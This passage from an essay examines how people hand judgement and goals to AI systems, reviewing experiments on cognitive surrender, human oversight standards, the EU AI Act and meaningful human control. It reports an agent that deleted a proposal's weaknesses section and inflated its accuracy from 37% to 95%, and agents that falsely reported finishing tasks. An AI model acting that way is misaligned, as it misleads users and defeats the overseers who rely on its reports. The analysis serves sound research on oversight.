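Approval fell well below average when there was evidence that people had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but it stayed above average when there was evidence that they had adopted a false belief. This is probably because the researchers often identified the first two kinds of harm by the user's regret, whereas someone with a false belief usually doesn't know that it is false.

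This matters because developers train AI systems partly on what users prefer. If they rewarded only thumbs up, they might train a system to take over more decisions. The researchers tested a preference model, which helps train the assistant by scoring answers on how good people would probably find them. They used 360 prompts designed to tempt a system into taking over. Choosing the answers the model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. That is better than following the raw ratings, but developers who wanted to discourage such answers would need to do more.

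Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest increase around June 2025. The researchers couldn't establish why. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that handing over a choice helped the person. Sharma and colleagues note that the British trial in which people readily followed an AI system's advice found no discernible long-term benefit to their wellbeing.

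### Following an AI system that is wrong

An experiment can show what people would have decided without the AI system, which conversation records can't. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, study what they call "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps thinking about the problem.

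Three preregistered experiments used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across the three experiments, 1,372 people worked through seven such puzzles each, for a total of 9,593 trials.

In the first experiment, some participants could consult a chatbot as much or as little as they liked before typing any answer they chose. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made people more confident (77%, compared with 65% without it), even though it was wrong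 about half the time.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates how gullible they were, because they consulted it on only about 53% of the puzzles it got wrong and so followed it on about 42% of them. The chatbot also made the mistake that people tend to make by themselves, so someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents, and asked only to make sure, would count as following it. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did.

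The participants had no reason to suspect that someone had told the chatbot to give wrong answers, so trusting it wasn't foolish. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be sensible.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers, even though the feedback had been exposing the chatbot's mistakes throughout.

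The table gives the share of puzzles that people in this experiment answered correctly, whether or not they consulted the chatbot.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People did better with pay and feedback in every row. But a wrong chatbot lowered their scores by about 19 points with pay and feedback, compared with about 12 points without them. People who were trying hard could do much better alone, so they had more to lose by listening to the chatbot.

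People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and people who did better on a test of fluid intelligence followed fewer. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made everyone less accurate but didn't clearly change how well people told good advice from bad.

Shaw and Nave describe cognitive surrender as "a deeper transfer of agency", but their experiments don't test whether people hand over goals. Each puzzle had one correct answer, and everybody knew that the aim was to find it, so goal uncertainty, in Krakauer's terms, was zero. People gave up the work of finding and checking an answer. The results are relevant to the woman with the biology degree because she would need the same habit of checking to notice a bad career plan, but they don't show that she would let a system decide what she wants.

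### Giving up on "I don't know"

A person who is unsure of her goal can leave the question open for a while. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether offering people an answer makes them less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about tiny details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose these questions because the AI model they used nearly always got them wrong.

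In the first experiment, people without AI left 36% of the questions unanswered, and people who could ask it left 6%. In a replication, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. People's confidence also rose. In an experiment that asked people how confident they were after every question, the average rose from about 30 out of 100 to about 76 when no money was at stake.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the experiments that scored accuracy, again with no money at stake, they got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Some of the people with AI must therefore have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the model's wrong one.

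In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. People who saw it and had money at stake declined 7% of the questions, got 14% right, and got about 79% wrong. At those rates they would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

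Haste may explain some of the effect in the experiments without money. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as declining to answer, and a participant in a hurry will copy an answer if one is on the screen. Haste explains the results with money less easily, since copying cost participants money. Because the model was wrong by design, the experiments also don't show how people behave when the advice is usually good.

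The results are a real example of the earlier objection that Krakauer's measure of capacity rewards quick certainty. The AI model reduced people's uncertainty very quickly, judging by their confidence, but cut the share of correct answers by about two-thirds. However, Marcoccia and colleagues asked only about facts, and people may be more willing to say "I don't know" when the question is about their own lives.

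### Instructions that leave something open

People can also hand over a choice by accident when their instructions leave something unspecified. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes examples from tests of AI agents that operate a computer. In one, the user asked the agent to share some notes with a person they barely knew but didn't say how much access to give. The agent left the setting on full access. In another, the user asked the agent to make sure a proposal would be accepted. The agent deleted the section on weaknesses and raised the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, when it could have just improved the writing.

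In both cases, the user had a goal but hadn't set its limits. Someone who asks for help getting a proposal accepted usually wants it done honestly but doesn't think to say so. The agent therefore decided how much honesty was worth giving up for success, which is a choice about goals as well as methods.

These examples show agents deciding what the user left unspecified, but not whether a person would accept those decisions. A user who reads the altered proposal and submits it anyway has accepted the agent's choice. If she submits it unread, she has taken on a goal she doesn't know about, and nothing has prompted her to reconsider. The agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, but any system that finishes a vaguely described job has to fill in the missing details or ask about them.

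### An AI system that uses people as tools

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual roles. They built a system in which an AI model runs a task and calls on a person as it would call a calculator or a search engine. The model has a profile of what the person can do, what she knows and what she has the authority to approve. It splits the task into steps and asks her for judgement, creativity, preferences or permission. Tang and colleagues say that "tool" describes how the work is coordinated and does not reduce her authority.

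In a test with 32 people, half planned a trip and half outlined a story. Each person did one 15-minute task with the system and a similar one with an ordinary chatbot, where the person led and asked for help.

| | Person leads | AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Quality of stories, scored by an AI model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Share of comparisons won with human judges | 37% | 61% |
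| Mental effort on stories | 87.9 | 70.6 |

People also put less effort into the travel plans when the AI led, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers in this study set the goal by choosing the trip, for instance from Las Vegas to Santa Maria, and the premise of the story. Participants supplied preferences within that goal, such as how much comfort to give up for a lower price. The AI model chose the order of the steps and when to ask. This is a clear case of people handing over the choice of how to reach a goal, and the work got better when they did.

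Participants also rated the system higher than the ordinary chatbot for how well it used their personal information and preferences, with an average of 5.6 against 3.6. A person can therefore have more say over the result when the system directs them than when they are nominally in charge but never mention a preference, such as a dislike of early flights. However, some participants reported feeling "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding points at which people can check the direction.

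The improvement might come mostly from the questions rather than from the AI leading. The study didn't test a chatbot that asks people about their preferences at the right moments but leaves them in charge. It was also small, and a short travel plan is weak evidence of what happens when a system directs someone for months.

Tang and colleagues started from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better at the task, but often made results worse when the AI was better. This is a problem for the earlier career example. The woman lost almost nothing by keeping the final decision because she seldom overruled the system wrongly, but the meta-analysis suggests that people working with a stronger system often don't manage this.

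Software called on people in this way long before language models. In VizWiz, a 2010 system that Tang and colleagues cite, blind people photographed something and asked a question about it, and the software passed the question to online workers. The workers carried out steps for a program, but the blind person set the goal every time. Tracing who asked for the result is therefore more useful than looking at who gives the instructions when judging whether people have become an AI system's instruments.

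### Taking judgement back

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long project. Some students who surrendered their judgement recovered it while they still had the tool, so agency transfer can be reversed.

Teams of four or five students designed and built a web application from a list of requirements, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. Some students first let the AI decide how the parts of the application should fit together. They then accepted code they could no longer evaluate and got stuck in their own program, which they couldn't understand. This made them need the AI even more. One called it an "intelligent gaslighter", and they described feeling ashamed, frustrated and detached from the work.

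This resembles Krakauer's loop between competence and reliance, but feelings also play a part. Cassee and colleagues think that students who had stopped caring about the project had even less reason to learn what they needed to know to escape the loop. They say that unfamiliar technology, deadlines outside the students' control and the expectation that students use AI pushed them toward surrender. Junior developers face the same pressures in their first jobs.

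Other students kept their judgement or got it back. What they needed was knowledge of the technologies that the AI was working with. They also changed how they used it. They:

- edited its plan before it wrote any code;
- had it work in small steps that they could test;
- asked it to explain the code it produced;
- kept each conversation to one problem, and started a new one when it went off track.

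A mid-course lecture and lab on working with AI, along with looser deadlines in the second half, seem to have helped.

These students learned enough about web development to tell whether the AI model's suggestions made sense, and none of them had to do the far larger job of rebuilding the model in their heads. This is direct evidence against the premise that a person must internalise the tool's model to take the choice back. The evidence is limited because it relies on self-reports, and a study of one course can't show how many people would manage the same or for how long. The researchers also left out teams with serious internal conflicts, and some of those teams may have coped worse.

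Cassee and colleagues couldn't detect surrender from students' answers to rating-scale survey questions. They found it only in what students wrote and said in their own words. Claude's users also gave high approval to potentially disempowering conversations. Together, these findings suggest that an employer or developer who relied on satisfaction scores could overlook people who had stopped judging the work for themselves.

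The students were also better able than many people to notice that something was wrong. They knew what the application was supposed to do because their teachers had set the requirements, and a program that nobody on the team can fix is hard to ignore. Someone following a career plan usually has no set requirements to check it against and no failure as obvious as a broken program.

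## What human oversight requires once the tool makes the choices

Laws and company policies usually respond to worries about capable AI by keeping a person in charge, but that person may have little control. The stronger demand for "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments backed the principle before anyone had a detailed account of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

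Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the way she decided on it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so her behaviour doesn't respond to her reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but her way of deciding isn't her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same two tests to people acting through machines.

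Tracking requires that the system would behave differently if the relevant human reasons, or the facts that matter to them, changed. Good results don't prove that it would. An image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and recognises that others may fairly hold her to account for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. The tracing condition then fails because no one meets both requirements.

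Wrongdoing is still possible when a system meets both conditions. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is to blame because she is in control of it.

### When the person's reasons are still forming

The woman with the biology degree could roughly test tracking by telling the AI system that she cares most about security, then starting again and saying that she cares most about variety. If the plan changes, the system responds to the reasons she gives it. But she consulted the system because she doesn't know which of those reasons is really hers, so the test can't show her whether the plan follows that one.

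Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which follows the temperature of the room. If a thermometer were wired to a heater that warmed the room until it matched the reading, the two would always agree, but only because the room was following the thermometer. If the system recommends hospital data analysis and she comes to value that work because of the recommendation, her values and the plan will agree in the same way.

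The 2018 account also leaves open which humans' reasons the system should track. This makes sense for a driverless car, which should follow traffic law and not one driver's interpretation of it. But an automated career adviser could also meet the condition by following its developer's idea of a good career rather than the user's.

Tracing may still be possible when a model is too large for anyone to understand, because the condition requires only an understanding of what the system can do and what effects it may have. This is much less than Krakauer's demand that the user rebuild its method in her mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes things a general can learn without reading the code, such as the weapon's accuracy, how easily an enemy could tamper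 with it, and whether staff could deactivate it immediately.

The woman could likewise check the system's reliability by asking it about jobs she already knows well. The model's size is still a problem, because people use a general-purpose system for far more tasks than anyone can test. Its developer may know how often it gives good career advice but not why it recommended this career to her.

### Three ways to divide control

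A person who approves every step without being able to judge it adds nothing to tracking. She would approve a bad step as readily as a good one, so her reasons make no difference to what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator whose job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Such a person doesn't satisfy tracing either, because she doesn't understand what she is approving, even if she accepts the blame.

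A person who sets limits and can stop the system has more control. For example, a woman using a system to apply for jobs might rule out those more than an hour from home and tell it not to send any application without asking her. The system tracks her reasons for these limits because its behaviour would change if she changed them. She can also satisfy the tracing condition for human control if she knows what the system might do within the limits.

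But limits can leave most of the choice to the system. Suppose she could enter a hundred careers, all equally likely to be right for her, and her limits rule out sixty. That reduces her uncertainty from about 6.6 bits to 5.3. If the system then picks one of the other forty, it settles the remaining 5.3 bits, or 80% of the original uncertainty.

In the third arrangement, the designer understands the system but the user doesn't. The system can track the designer's reasons, and the designer can meet the tracing condition by also accepting responsibility for what the system does. The system would then be under meaningful human control, exercised by the designer rather than the user.

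| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every step but can't judge it | Her approval doesn't provide it | She doesn't satisfy it, though someone else might |
| A person sets limits and can stop the system | Satisfied for her limits, but not for choices within them | Satisfied if she knows what the system can do and accepts responsibility |
| The designer understands the system and the user doesn't | Satisfied for the designer's reasons, and for the user's only if the designer provides for them | Satisfied if the designer accepts responsibility |

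The last row shows what the standard leaves out. The standard is meant to keep some human responsible for what a machine does, and it can do that even if the user chooses nothing.

### When approval becomes a ceremony

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that a person's approval is meaningful only if she can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Without these powers, her approval may become a formality, and she may be blamed for something she could not control. Explanations and confidence scores are not enough, since neither has reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

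Even an approver with all these powers may not use them, because people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias. In Shaw and Nave's 2026 experiment on cognitive surrender, participants missed about eight in ten of the AI's mistakes when they received neither pay nor feedback, and about six in ten when they received both. The puzzles had tempting wrong answers, so the rates may differ elsewhere, but few approvers at work learn immediately after each decision whether they were right.

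A second approver helps only in part. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each missed 58% of errors, as the group with pay and feedback did, and their misses were independent, both would miss about a third of errors. The real share would probably be higher, because they see the same output and will often miss the same mistakes.

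Reviewing everything also takes time. If an agent handles 40 messages an hour and its user spends 90 seconds checking each one, checking takes the whole hour, and she might as well answer them herself. Zheng and colleagues suggest delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for those that are costly, risky or hard to reverse. This saves time, but many small, reversible steps can add up to a choice of goal without any of them reaching the threshold for review.

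### Oversight before and after the agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of small decisions that are each reasonable but add up to a pattern the user does not want. In its example, the leader of a research group has an AI agent that answers messages and schedules her meetings. Over a week, the agent declines a series of requests, each for a good reason, such as a full slot. Most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She cares a great deal about supervising students and would reject this pattern, but she cannot see it from any single refusal.

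Baum and colleagues explain the failure with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons concern the action at hand, such as whether to decline this meeting. Distal reasons are the plans, values and commitments behind many actions. A self-driving car could track proximal reasons perfectly, responding correctly to every pedestrian and junction, but ignore its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

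Their remedy is to do more of the oversight before and after the agent acts. The group leader writes what they call a normative agenda, which covers:

- what the agent should pursue;
- what it may and may not do;
- which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
- when it must hand a decision back to her.

Afterwards she reads the record as a whole, looks for patterns and revises the agenda.

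This suits people with unsettled goals better than approving each step, because they don't need to know everything they value in advance. The group leader learns how much supervision matters to her when she sees the agent neglect it. She may also find that she doesn't know how to weigh two commitments, and can record that as an open question. The woman could have the system sort thirty vacancies, then notice which of its rejections bother her.

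The method is weaker when someone is choosing what kind of life to have. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that, to meet the tracking condition, a system must track reasons that really count in favour of an action, whether or not they motivate anyone. Baum and colleagues take up this argument. Veluwenkamp acknowledges that if such reasons hold for everybody, tracking them doesn't show whose control the system is under. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons belong to a particular person because of her roles. A supervisor, for example, has duties to her students before she writes anything down, and those duties supply much of the agenda. A woman choosing a career has few such defaults for the decision because she is still choosing which role to take.

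If the person overseeing an agent revises her agenda to match whatever the agent did, she may be adopting its priorities. Writing down what she expects before she reads the record of the agent's actions would at least make this easier to notice.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspections can turn into "oversight theatre". They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so an inspection that relied on an agent's own account would miss some failures. If no available system can follow and expose an agenda well enough, they think people should postpone high-risk uses. If people do use a system, its principal, the person who delegates to it, must answer for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she was not at fault. That obligation might make her more careful, but it doesn't help her understand what she wants.

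### Control by degrees

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) treats scientists' control over their methods as a matter of degree. Scientists have more "epistemic control" when a method responds better to their standards (tracking) and when they can better explain how it reaches its results (tracing). Biologists who copy DNA in a laboratory can compare each step with accepted benchmarks and explain how the product came about. Scientists have much less control over a model that classifies scans as cancerous because of non-medical information accidentally left in the images.

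By this measure, the Riemann proof was high on tracking when it came out, since the checkers confirmed that it proved the right statement, but low on tracing. The woman may have nearly full control over the system's search for vacancies but very little over its judgement that hospitals would suit her.

Ratti rejects Paul Humphreys's pessimistic view that machine learning can push people out of the centre of science, arguing that Humphreys neglects important parts of the work that scientists can still control. But Ratti also argues that using machine learning can commit scientists to subtle choices of method that affect the aims of science. If so, scientists could control each stage while the tool gradually changed what they were trying to find out.

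### What laws and companies protect

Rules that call for human control can protect people's power to stop a system, their understanding of it, or their choice of goals. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) also distinguish the power to define goals from final authority over crucial choices, and want people to have both. Their examples of goals, accurate diagnosis in medicine and impartiality in court, are ones that society would set for a system. A user's choice of her own goals needs separate protection, because even if society defined a career adviser's purpose perfectly, the adviser could still choose her career for her.

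Article 14 of the AI Act mainly protects overseers' ability to understand and stop a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, though Shaw and Nave's results suggest that awareness alone may not help much.

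The article contains no rule about who chooses the goals. It is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A career plan that someone follows without much thought need not threaten any of these. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, which probably don't include a general assistant that someone asks for career advice. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, a recent amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products such as machinery and toys.

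The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand on 30 November 2026, when he called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A member of parliament had asked him about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", and later published the exchange (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham responded by quoting the AI Security Institute, a government body, on the possibility that AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. The principle could cover all three kinds of control, but the concern behind it is that humanity might lose the power to direct or stop AI development.

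OpenAI comes closer to protecting the choice of goals. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency. The foundation, however, is another of the five, faithfulness to human intent, and models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. This works well for someone who knows what she wants. But if the woman asks a model to choose a career for her, it could faithfully do so and leave her with less of a choice. Respecting her agency might mean asking her some questions first.

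| | Power to stop | Understanding | User's choice of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Explicit | Explicit | Not covered |
| UK prime minister's principle | Implied | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Models should act subject to human oversight | Honesty and transparency are one of the values | Human agency is a value, but faithfulness to intent is the foundation |

The power to stop an AI system is useful only if someone wants to use it. The campaign group PauseAI quotes a House of Lords Library briefing on "passive loss of control", which could occur if people stopped exercising appropriate control themselves. This describes agency transfer better than an AI system refusing to shut down does, because the woman can close the program whenever she likes but has no reason to until she doubts the plan.

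### Remedies and their limits

Krakauer recommends building competence before introducing a tool. He would let learners use transparent tools early, because practice with them builds skill, and withhold opaque ones until "long after competence is secure". But in his model everyone eventually loses the skill once an opaque tool is introduced, so introducing it late would only delay the loss. Competence in choosing goals is also harder to schedule than competence in arithmetic. A school can give students practice in comparing options and noticing what they enjoy, but nobody can master the choice of a career before facing it.

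Transparent tools help most when a person lacks facts. If a job-ranking tool shows a woman which vacancies and salaries its ranking depends on, she can check them and change the weights. If she hasn't decided whether security matters more to her than variety, seeing the full calculation will show her where to enter that preference but won't help her form it.

Another remedy is for the system to ask questions and let the person supply the goal. It could ask which days at work she has enjoyed, and suggest a week of shadowing before it recommends anything. Chan and colleagues' model supports the shadowing, since their robot did better when it first made the person try a range of options. But the choice of questions can also steer her, and the trial by Soh and colleagues suggests that a conversation may help her less than writing in a journal. She could easily write first and consult the system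 afterwards, but no study described here has tested that order.

Krakauer's model more clearly supports working periodically without the tool. His equation for reliance is linear in availability, so if availability changes much faster than skills do, only its average matters. Suppose a coding assistant has an availability of 0.95. This is above the threshold of 0.87, so a competent programmer who used it every day would eventually lose her skill. If she worked without it one day in five, the average would be 0.76 and she would keep her skill. A programmer who was already dependent would need an average below 0.38, which means working without it more than three days in five.

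These figures depend on Krakauer's invented parameters and a fully transparent tool, but they suggest that keeping a skill takes much less abstinence from the tool than recovering one. The practice also has to include the part of the task the tool has taken over, which for Casner and colleagues' pilots was navigation more than handling the aircraft. By the same logic, someone who wants to keep the ability to choose should make some real decisions unaided, and writing her own job applications for a career the system picked wouldn't count.

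### The case for chosen deference

Some transfers of choice need no remedy. Nobody has time to think hard about every decision, and choosing which ones to leave to a better judge is one way of running one's own life. A woman who cares about her research and finds pensions boring may have good reason to let an AI system choose her fund.

Airline pilots defer in this way when two aircraft are dangerously close. By default, they follow the collision avoidance system, because a person may be too slow. They can override it, and there are rules for when they should, such as when the other pilot is plainly ignoring the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place much of the pilot's responsibility before the emergency, when she should check that the cockpit will let her do what she ought to. In doing so, she relies on the engineers and inspectors who did their part. She can therefore be in control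 of the flight even while following the system's instructions.

Their account also allows for people who defer to something that has no judgement. Someone who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the result is random, and they have to answer for it. If several careers are on a par for the woman, in Chang's sense, she could let the AI system pick one in the same spirit, and the decision would still be hers.

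People know that a coin's choice is arbitrary, but they may not realize when a system's choice is too. If someone believes that the system has discovered the right career for her, when it has only picked one of several that would have done equally well, she has misunderstood her own decision. She may then stick with the plan through two unhappy years, although she would have abandoned a coin's choice after a month. The pilots' example doesn't cover this problem, because everyone on board already agrees that the aircraft should not collide.

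Choosing to defer is therefore easiest to defend when the person knows roughly how good the judge is at this kind of decision and sets a time to reconsider. She could take the hospital job for a year and, before the year ends, decide without the system whether to stay. If she defers often, reviewing one decision may not be enough. Each choice may have a good reason behind it, as with the meetings that the research leader's agent declined, but she may still object to the pattern when she sees ten years of choices together.
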